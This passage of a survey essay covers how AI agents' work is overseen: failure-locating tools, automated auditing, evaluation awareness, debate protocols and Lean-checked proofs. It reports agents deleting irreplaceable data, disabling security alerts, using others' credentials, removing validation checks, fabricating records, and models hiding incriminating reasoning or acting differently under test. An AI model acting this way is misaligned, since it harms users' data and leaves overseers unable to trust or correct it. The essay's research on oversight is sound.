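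Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one, a score appeared to improve because samples derived from the validation data had got into the training data. In another, a new method beat the old one, but the two had different search budgets. Codex disclosed the problem in all five tasks when it had the review tools and in none when it didn't. These are useful examples, but five selected cases don't show how often the tools would work. The main experiments also scored monitors rather than people, so they don't show whether a user would make the right decision after seeing the evidence.

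### Finding the step where a run went wrong

A tool that took reviewers to the first mistake could save them even more time. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs. Most involved work in a computer terminal, 565 were software repairs, and 102 were bioinformatics analyses. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.

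The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a run contained a mistake (Cohen's kappa of 0.77) and on which step it was (0.73), where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This supports Hubinger's claim that people can follow what agents do. However, the software and terminal runs averaged only about 30 steps and came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since replaced. About 43% of failed runs also had no single decisive mistake.

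The first mistake matters because it tends to lead to others. In software repair, agents got a step wrong 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one. After their first mistake, they recovered and solved the task only 30.5% of the time. Yet about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct, so a reviewer who read only the end would usually see nothing wrong.

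An agent can do damage even when it completes its task. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and then finished its task. Rahman and colleagues identified 65 unsafe actions. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and a keyword search would have missed 77%. Human annotators had labelled 54% of the unsafe actions as correct steps, because they were looking for mistakes that stopped an agent from solving its task.

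Rahman and colleagues then asked six general-purpose models to find the first mistake. The best results were 27% on software repairs, 32% on terminal work and 63% on bioinformatics, but the bioinformatics runs averaged about ten steps and only 38 of them had failed. An answer that is a few steps off can still help a person who is willing to read the surrounding steps. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of failed software runs and came within three steps in 49%.

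Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but false alarms would still be a problem in practice. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failed software runs but, based on its reported precision, also flagged about 55% of the successful ones. Roughly half of the runs in this test were failures. If only 5% of runs failed, GPT-5.5 would flag 56% of all runs, and only 7% of those would be real failures, barely more than the 5% in a random sample.

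All six models are older than the current generation, so newer ones may do better. Rahman and colleagues instead trained Scout, a small model with about 4 billion parameters, for this job. They had another model explain why each step in 1,904 labelled runs was right or wrong, and trained Scout to imitate those explanations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward Scout when its labels matched the human-verified ones.

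The reward had to account for the fact that most steps are correct. Suppose a run has 27 correct steps and three mistakes. A verifier that calls every step correct gets 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the mistakes, so averaging the two gives it a score of 0.5 for finding nothing. Rahman and colleagues multiplied the two instead:

r = 0.7 · (R_c · R_i) + 0.3 · v

Here R_c is the share of correct steps labelled as correct, R_i is the share of mistakes labelled as mistakes, and v is 1 if the verifier is right about whether the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise. The lazy verifier now scores 0. A verifier that correctly labels 24 of the 27 correct steps and two of the three mistakes scores about 0.71. For runs with no mistakes, R_c · R_i becomes 1 if the verifier labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

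Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates failures better than much larger models, although they don't give its accuracy in the text. They give more detail on using Scout to pick the best of an agent's several attempts at a task. On terminal tasks, Scout's picks raised the success rate from 82% to 90%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised it to 84%. On software repairs, Scout raised the rate from 75.6% to 78.0%, which was only three more tasks out of 500 than the best general-purpose model. On bioinformatics tasks, which Scout wasn't trained on, the rate rose from 50.1% to 53.2%.

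These results are only indirect evidence that Scout would help a reviewer, because picking a good attempt is different from showing a person where a bad one went wrong. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) warn of a problem that RLHF also has. If developers train agents on step-by-step scores and evaluate them with similar scores, the training and the evaluation may both rest on the same mistaken idea of progress.

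### Using one model to audit another

The tools above help people read existing runs. Automated auditing creates new ones, which lets developers look for behaviour that is too rare to show up in a sample or too dangerous to wait for.

An audit starts with an instruction, such as "find out whether the model will hide an awkward result from a client". A model called the auditor turns this into a scenario. It writes the background, plays the client and makes up the results of tool calls. The model being tested, called the target, responds as it would in ordinary use. The auditor can then add pressure, such as a deadline, and continue for many turns. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores the target's behaviour, so people can review the most worrying cases first.

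Anthropic values long simulated interactions because they can reveal behaviour that is less likely to appear in ordinary pre-release testing. It also exchanges findings with other developers, since no single team can try every scenario.

OpenAI treats auditing as one of three ways to measure alignment. It also uses fixed tests for known problems, such as agents that get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. These tests let it compare one model with the next, but they cover only problems somebody has already thought of.

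OpenAI's other source of evidence is what models do during training and in real use. For example, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Few test designers would probably think of that. But observation finds only the failures that arise in the tasks people give the model and that the monitors can detect, and a rare failure may take a long time to appear.

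*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how these methods can work together. OpenAI reports that limited internal use of a long-running model produced new kinds of failure that its existing tests hadn't captured. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and gave users more visibility and control before restoring limited access. People learned about the problem and responded to it, but only after the model had started doing real work.

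Auditing is meant to find more of these failures in advance. OpenAI gives its auditor agents a lot of computing power and lets them change a task, watch what the target model does and adapt the next attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and making up replacement records without telling the user. After confirming a finding, OpenAI can turn it into a fixed test for later models.

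### When a model knows it is being tested

In any simulated test, a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can distort results in either direction, since a model may behave well for the test or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

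Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and it suspects a test in 40% of audit runs. If it never misbehaves when it is suspicious, the audit will find misbehaviour in 3% of runs. If it misbehaves in 20% of the suspicious runs, the audit will find misbehaviour in 11%. A developer who knew only that the model was often suspicious wouldn't know whether to adjust the audit's figure up or down.

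OpenAI found an example of tests making models look worse when it studied metagaming. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses this term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common during some of the training of OpenAI's o3 and later models. In OpenAI's study, models that did a lot of it followed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For instance, a model that reasons that a test is measuring persistence might treat a warning as an obstacle to overcome.

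The test was a poor guide to how often any model would ignore a warning in production, but models that scored better on it still tended to behave better there. That made it useful for choosing between models. OpenAI found the result somewhat surprising, and one finding about warnings doesn't show that models are safer in use generally.

A different OpenAI experiment is more concerning. Researchers trained a model on invented documents about tasks it couldn't complete without breaking a rule. Some documents indicated that graders rewarded secretly breaking the rule, and others that graders rewarded admitting failure. The model's honesty in alignment tests depended on which behavior it believed graders rewarded. A model that thinks graders want honesty could therefore pass an honesty test without being honest elsewhere.

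Developers usually detect evaluation awareness by searching the chain of thought for comments about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such comments appear in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests where someone tries to trick the model into breaking its rules. More comments were expected in those tests because the model sometimes points out the trick.

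These comments can be hard to interpret. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes simulations run with Petri, an automated auditing tool, after a security incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most of the models tested raised the possibility, in a majority of runs, that internet services such as GitHub were simulated. The same transcript often contained statements both that the services were real and that they were simulated. A summary reporting that the model "thought it was in a test" would leave out the statements that the services were real. A commenter on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* compares turning a reasoning trace into a single coherent story to reading tea leaves.

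A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and comments about grading can become rarer during training. Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was unusually aware of being evaluated and could manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information. A clean chain of thought from such a model is weak evidence of good behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model commented on being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

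### Making tests more like real use

Telling a model that it is in real use doesn't stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told this still put the probability that they were being evaluated at 15–55%. Prompts written in the style of AI researchers raised the probability by a further 13–27%. This suggests that test designers should use ordinary users' words where they can. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes using real public chats, which would also help outside researchers who can't see a company's private records.

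OpenAI can use its own records to test a new model. It removes identifying details from past conversations and has the new model continue from the same point. For agents, another model imitates the tool results, using a snapshot of the original files and the recorded tool calls. The new agent can then act differently from the original without affecting real files or systems.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested the method on kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half between models. In 8 of 11 cases, the method's predictions were closer to the new model's rates than the previous model's production rates were. The predictions were also closer than estimates from deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases where the researchers could compare the two. Models showed about as much evaluation awareness in the simulations as in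 real use, while the rates in traditional tests varied widely.

The number of comparisons is small, and the method can't easily measure very rare failures. The simulated tool results can also contain inconsistencies that reveal they are fake, and OpenAI expects newer models to get better at noticing them. Hubinger also recommends testing models on records of real high-stakes work, such as AI research inside a company, but he thinks models will eventually recognise these tests too, because past work differs systematically from future work. He argues that better tests are still worth building because they make it harder for a model to sabotage research without being caught first, which gives researchers more time.

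## The view that AI systems should help people judge

Search tools and automated audits can take a reviewer to the right part of a transcript, but she still has to decide whether the work there is sound. Some researchers want AI systems to help with that decision too. The models would break a judgement she can't make into smaller ones she can, until she can settle the question by checking a claim herself rather than simply taking a model's word for it.

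### When checking is easier than doing

In 2024, Leike said that these methods share the idea that evaluating AI systems should be easier than generating their output. Evaluation is easier for many tasks. For example, a computer can check the two prime factors of a large number almost instantly by multiplying them, but finding those factors can take impractically long. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of the board game Go, where a novice can't judge a champion's move but can tell from the final score who won.

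Computer scientists draw a similar distinction. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

The idea is much less plausible for claims that something is absent. A biologist can check an agent's claim that a drug affects a certain gene by looking at that gene, but she has no single place to look if the agent claims that nothing contaminated the samples. Checking is also hard when the reviewer's criteria are incomplete. She can confirm that an analysis passes every test she knows, but realising that it needs another test may take more understanding than doing the analysis did. She can also need a day to find a bug that takes only a minute to confirm.

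So these methods need a more specific assumption, which is that difficult work usually contains a small claim a person can check to determine whether the work is good. They differ mainly in how they find that claim.

### Decomposition

Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for a person to judge. In 2021, OpenAI used it to train a model to summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had summarised the whole book. People could judge a later summary against the summaries it was based on, without reading the book.

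Suppose a book has 100 passages of 1,000 words, and the model summarizes each in 100 words. It then condenses every ten summaries into one, and the resulting ten into a summary of the whole book. That makes 111 summaries, and checking any one means reading about 1,100 words.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a general version called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable time. Iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, turns this into a training method. As Irving and colleagues explain it, a person divides a question into subquestions, a model answers them, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer, so it learns to answer the original question directly and can help with harder ones.

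Small mistakes add up in a large tree. If people judge each of the 111 summaries correctly 99% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they get all of them right is 0.99^111, or about 33%. A detail can also look unimportant in its own passage but matter when combined with another. A summary of chapter 2 may reasonably leave out a clue that explains chapter 30, and nobody reading the higher summaries will know it is missing. The same could happen to the biologist's three dropped samples.

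### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, divides the evaluation instead of the work. For the biologist's agent, it might go as follows:

1. People grade explanations of whether a single sample was good enough to keep. Developers use these grades to train a helper that assesses samples.
2. With that helper's advice, people grade a harder kind of explanation, about whether removing certain samples changed the result. Those grades train another helper.
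3. With both helpers, people compare complete reports, and their choices train the reward model for the agent itself.

Each helper has an easier task than the model it helps people evaluate, so the helper should be easier to evaluate. People start with tasks they can judge without help and work up to ones they can't.

Mistakes in the first step can carry over into later ones. If the people in the first step prefer confident explanations to correct ones, the helper learns to sound confident, and people in the third step rely on it without knowing about the problem. The agent is then trained against raters and helpers who share a weakness, which it may learn to exploit.

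### Critique

A critic is a model that points to a flaw, so a person has to check only that flaw. It might tell the biologist that the code in round 14 removed sample 31 even though the sample met the lab's quality standard. She can confirm this in a minute, though she might never have found it herself.

To train the critic that Leike described in 2024, OpenAI had people insert bugs into ChatGPT's answers to programming tasks and record what they had done. OpenAI then trained the critic with RLHF, rewarding it for being helpful and pointing out flaws. Leike noted that the real goal was for people to reach more accurate verdicts. Rewarding helpfulness may not serve that goal, because a criticism can be convincing but wrong.

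A related method, checkability training, aims to make the work easier to check. Developers train one model to solve problems correctly and another to solve them incorrectly, and they train both to convince a smaller model that their solutions are right. The smaller model learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the first model has to write solutions that a weaker reader can verify. OpenAI tried this on school mathematics, where the developers already had the answers.

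If a critic raises no objections, that is evidence that the work is sound only if the critic would have found a flaw had there been one. When it does object, someone has to check the objection, which may itself be subtly flawed. A second model could point out the flaw in the objection, and the critic could reply. Irving and colleagues describe debate as the natural limit of this sequence.

### A debate about one gene

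In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model told her the most useful true things, and that model wins while the other loses. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend something false. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Here is an invented debate about the biologist's experiment, in which twenty animals received the drug and twenty did not. The agent's report lists gene K as affected. The lab had decided in advance to call a gene affected only if its average activity differed by at least 25% between the two groups. One model (the defender) supports the report, and the other (the challenger) argues that the drug did not affect gene K.

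The defender begins by arguing that the treated animals average 130, above the threshold of 125, on a scale where the untreated animals average 100. The challenger doesn't dispute the arithmetic but objects that the average covers only 17 of the 20 treated animals, because the agent dropped three samples.

The defender replies that the lab's rules required this. The rules exclude any sample with an RNA quality score below 7 out of 10, since a low score means the molecules being measured have broken down. According to the defender, all three samples scored below 7.

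The challenger could now attack the rule or any of the three exclusions. It picks sample 31, which had a reading of 20 for gene K, and claims that its quality score was 8.9. If sample 31 goes back in, the average for treated animals becomes

(17 × 130 + 20) / 18 = 123.9

This is below 125, so gene K no longer counts as affected. The defender accepts the reading and the arithmetic but insists that the score was 5.9. Everything now depends on one number. The biologist opens the lab's original quality file and finds the line:

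`sample 31, treated, RNA quality 8.9`

The challenger wins, and the biologist has only had to read one line of data and check one sum. The other two samples may really have been faulty, in which case checking one of the three at random would have given her a two-thirds chance of finding nothing wrong. She needed an opponent that could find the problem and had an incentive to point it out.

She also relied on statements that nobody disputed. If the reading of 20 had been false, the defender could have won by saying so. Its silence is therefore evidence that the reading was right. The defender also can't switch to another argument, because Irving and colleagues treat switching as an admission of defeat. This keeps the debate on one line of argument instead of covering every possible one.

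If the two models had disagreed about the average of 130 itself, the defender could have given a total for each half of the samples. The challenger would have said which total was wrong, and they would have split that half again. This method can narrow seventeen readings down to one in at most five rounds, and 20,000 in at most fifteen.

This works only if the debaters can't alter the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that debating the result of a coin toss is useless if the coin stays hidden. If the agent could edit the quality file, the line for sample 31 would prove nothing. The debate also can't show whether the lab's instrument measured that sample correctly.

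### What a limited judge can decide

To work out how powerful debate could be, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time. If one model makes a single statement x about a question q, the correct answer is "yes" when

∃x such that H(q, x) = 1

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". This covers the problems in NP, where the model finds a solution and the judge checks it. In a debate, the correct answer is "yes" when

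∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

The symbol ∀ means "for all". The defender has an opening statement that leaves it a reply to anything the challenger says, and so on until the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in the class PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both sides play optimally and the number of statements is polynomial in the size of the question. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved this.

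Suppose, for example, that the defender claims there are 78,498 primes below one million. It also has to say how many there are below 500,000, which implies a count for each half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the challenger says which. After about twenty such splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Optimal play requires the challenger to know the correct count for each half, so that it can tell which half contains the mistake. Finding those counts is easy below one million but infeasible for numbers with hundreds of digits, and the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

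### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) showed that an honest debater can succeed with much less computation. In the paper's simplest protocol, the defender writes out every step of its argument, the challenger names one step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The models can also question separate copies of each other that haven't seen the debate, which makes it harder to keep a lie consistent.

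If the full argument takes T steps, the honest side's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

A second protocol allows for people disagreeing about a step. The defender states how likely a person is to agree with the step, and if the challenger objects, the judge tests that figure by collecting many verdicts. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of verdicts grows with K², where K is defined so that if no step's probability changes by more than δ, the final answer's probability changes by at most K · δ.

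This number is constant only if K doesn't rise with the length of the work. Even a constant number can be enormous. With K = 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were proving that a limit exists, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge needs to read only 23 bits to settle a dispute about a computation with roughly a million elementary logical operations. Twenty bits identify the operation the challenger disputes, and the other three give its two inputs and claimed output. The researchers found that the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size for essentially everything that debate can decide, but they again assumed all-powerful debaters.

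More importantly, the 2023 result applies only to arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. The biologist's sixty rounds could meet this condition, and so could 6,000 rounds of ordinary statistics. An agent's conclusion would not meet the condition if it rested on reasoning that nobody could follow, however much time they had.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

The debate about gene K was shorter than a fully written argument because the defender expanded only the claims the challenger disputed. A dishonest defender can take advantage of this.

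Suppose the defender claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both models can use a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The defender divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. The challenger knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If it guesses right, the defender divides that range into ten smaller ones. A challenger that guesses every time has only a one in 10²⁰ chance of picking the right range in all of the first twenty rounds.

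This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument so large that even the honest side can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* credits Beth Barnes with describing the problem in 2020 and notes that such arguments had arisen naturally in earlier experiments. A biology agent might do something similar by dividing the claim "contamination didn't cause this result" into 5,000 claims about possible sources, one of them false.

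It wouldn't help to let the challenger win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it." The challenger could say the same about a true argument of that size, and the judge couldn't tell the true argument from the flawed one.

### Prover–estimator debate

Prover–estimator debate, which appeared in 2025, no longer requires the challenger to find the flaw. The challenger becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is:

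1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is "yes".
2. The prover splits the question into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim. The prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will disagree with the previous one.
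5. A person judges the last claim. If the prover named the right direction, it gains the amount by which the estimator was wrong, and otherwise it loses that amount.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average it gets

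0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover no longer benefits from hiding the flaw from everyone. Its other reward depends on how well its original answer matches the estimator's first probability, so it does best by answering correctly.

The guarantee for honest provers rests on two main assumptions. The prover must know the correct answer to every subclaim in its argument. The argument must also be stable, which means that changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ · ε, for some modest number ρ. If there are d levels of splitting, then on nearly every question where these assumptions hold, an honest prover's expected payoff is at least

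1 / ρ^(d+1)

Against a suitable estimator, any prover's average payoff is at most

P(its answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computing power. The upper limit holds even for unstable arguments and subclaims that nobody can answer. A prover with no stable argument loses even when it is right, so this failure leads to rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

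These guarantees are weaker than they may sound. The upper limit applies to the average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. It also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator then adapts to it, and real training may not reach that point. The estimator's work is "comparable" to the prover's only if the prover splits each claim into very few parts, because the bound in the proof grows roughly eightfold with each extra part. The paper's current version, from July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

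### Arguments that depend on every part

The stability condition excludes many ordinary arguments. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) illustrate the condition with a claim that most published papers support some conclusion. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the defender says that 66 of them support it. If most do not, then at most 49 do, so the defender must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A challenger that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the defender says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one error is enough to overturn the majority, and the chance of finding it may be as low as one in fifty.

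Li and colleagues built a simpler debate around this difference. The challenger either shows that the defender's argument is too fragile, in which case the defender loses, or picks one part to examine further. To pick a part, the challenger gives each one a weight, so that any set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It uses the weights that meet this condition with the smallest total, called ρ. If it then picks a part at random in proportion to these weights, it has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one whenever the conclusion is false. The challenger can do this without knowing where the flaw is, as long as it understands how the argument fits together.

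Their protocol handles the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate, with a stronger guarantee. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every question rather than on average.

The number of debates needed depends on how many times the defender splits the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, only one debate in 4⁵ = 1,024 might catch a lie, so a 95% chance of catching it could take about 3,000 debates, each ending in a judgement. That is far less work than checking all 9.5 billion end points of an argument with 99 parts at each of five levels. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from verdicts. If every split has a ρ of at least 4, being right 90% of the time would take more than 800 judgements.

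The theory removes the advantage of an obfuscated argument by excluding arguments in which a single flaw can go unnoticed. This is reasonable for evidence from several independent experiments, but it is a serious restriction for a long agent run, which people would most naturally defend by saying that every step was correct. For 6,000 steps that must all be right, ρ is 6,000. Repeatedly splitting the run into halves doesn't help, because each split has a ρ of 2, and thirteen levels of splitting give 2¹³ = 8,192.

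Mathematical proofs have the same form, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests leaving those parts to proof-checking software. Much of biology falls in between. The biologist may have several independent measurements of a gene, but if the same faulty code processed them all, that one fault can make all of them wrong.

### Work that doesn't split, and matters of taste

Some judgements depend on how the parts combine. Suppose the biologist asks which of the 212 genes most deserves another year of study. One candidate has a weak connection to the disease, a promising result in mice and a cheap test that is already available. Another has stronger evidence but would need two more years of preparation. People can check each of these facts and still disagree about the choice.

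Irving and colleagues suggest letting one of the debating models summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works when the evidence combines through a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure that it works in general. If an argument relies on many weak pieces of evidence, the challenging model can make the argument look bad by attacking the weakest piece. They propose that the models state how confident they are in each point, so that a model loses over a weak point only if it overstated its confidence. The judge then has to combine the probabilities, which people often find difficult.

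Questions of taste may have no final fact to check. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, two models debate whether a traveller should go to Alaska or Bali on holiday. One objects that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an express service takes two weeks. Debate is well suited to that dispute. But if the traveller can get to both places, the models may only be able to describe beaches and glaciers. They could also argue that the choice is too close to call, and the judge should reward this if they justify it. The judge has to be strict, though, or the models could avoid every difficult question this way.

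Disagreement between people is easier to handle than the absence of a right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a model that reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree. If the challenger objects, raters vote, and the model wins if the result is close to its prediction. This makes the raters' opinion the standard, so if most experts wrongly dismiss a new idea, this kind of debate will reward the model that best predicts their dismissal.

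The same problem affects factual questions, because the theorems treat human judgement as the final authority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are reliably wrong about some of the claims they check. An honest debater may also need a premise that both models accept but the judge doesn't, or a concept that would take the judge years to learn.

Developers can detect some failed debates by asking the judge for her opinion after each statement, as Irving and colleagues recommend. If she is still changing her mind at the end, the debate hasn't settled anything. A stable opinion is harder to interpret, because she may have believed the answer before the debate began.

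## The view that results should be checked instead of reasoning

Debate, critique and decomposition all end with a person judging a claim. For some work, a person can instead test the result and ignore how the model reached it. If a model writes a program to convert dates between calendars, she can run it on dates whose conversions she already knows.

On this view, developers should focus on outcome checks, which test the result itself, for example with proof checkers, software tests or laboratory assays. Process checks examine the steps instead, for example by reading a transcript round by round or rewarding a model for each sound step. A process check takes more work as the run gets longer, while an outcome check can take the same amount of work after 6,000 rounds as after sixty. The result of a software test also doesn't depend on how persuasively the model writes.

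### How a proof assistant works

Mathematics is the best case for this view. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check:

1. Someone writes the theorem in Lean as a formal statement, with a precise definition of every term.
2. A person or model writes a proof, often using short commands such as "simplify both sides".
3. Lean's software expands these commands into individual inferences.
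4. A small program called the kernel compares each inference with a fixed set of logical rules, and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. The model and the commands can be full of bugs, because the kernel checks every inference they produce. A reader therefore doesn't need to read a 100,000-line proof to know whether it is right. She has to trust the kernel, which is the same for every theorem, and read the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

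Someone checking a Lean proof should also make sure that it has no gaps. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing step, or add an axiom, which is an assumption without a proof. Lean can list both automatically. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs for OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a set of results published in August 2026, contained no `sorry`.

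Lean checks every step of the written proof, but this is still a check on the model's output, since it ignores the model's chain of thought and failed attempts. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, presents formal proofs as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. Checking a proof can also be quicker than discovering it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

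### When the formal statement is wrong

The kernel compares a proof with the formal statement, not with what the author had in mind. Take Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose the author forgets the word "positive". Lean's natural numbers include zero, so one line is enough to "disprove" the theorem:

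`example : ∃ x y z n : ℕ, n > 2 ∧ x^n + y^n = z^n := ⟨0, 1, 1, 3, by norm_num⟩`

Suppose someone formalises Fermat's Last Theorem but forgets to exclude zero. An AI system could then disprove the formal statement with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof would be valid, but it would have nothing to do with Fermat's theorem, which is about positive integers. Any mathematician would notice this mistake, but might not notice one in a statement that relies on dozens of specialised definitions. Contradictory assumptions are even worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them.

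Someone still has to read the formal statement carefully. The formalisation benchmark on Lean's site uses careful review for new problems and automatic checks for solutions. It also helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement before the proof exists. *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes Formal Conjectures, an open collection of formal statements that Google DeepMind launched in 2025. A model that has to prove one of these statements can't make the problem easier by rewording it.

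### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unpublished model, along with Lean proofs of many of the results (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%.

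About 42% of the main results had a complete Lean proof, so their formal statements are almost certainly true. However, four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

For the other 58%, readers have only a written argument, and any step could be wrong. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof containing that error. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The problems were found after release, but accounts differ on who found them. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays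 OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version. Checking those by hand will be slow. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

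Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Those failures help people judge how capable the model is, but they don't affect whether a particular Lean proof is valid. In most other outcome checks, failed attempts do affect how much a success means. If an agent tests 4,000 genes that a drug doesn't affect, using the usual 5% threshold, about 200 will look affected by chance. A biologist can't interpret a positive result unless she knows how many tests the agent ran.

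A valid proof can still have other faults. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that a Lean proof doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August, which had Lean proofs, used earlier ideas without properly citing them. Aaronson (2026) argues in *The Mathocalypse* that human understanding should stay central because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do all sorts of new things with them. That understanding isn't needed just to know whether a theorem is true.

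### Software tests

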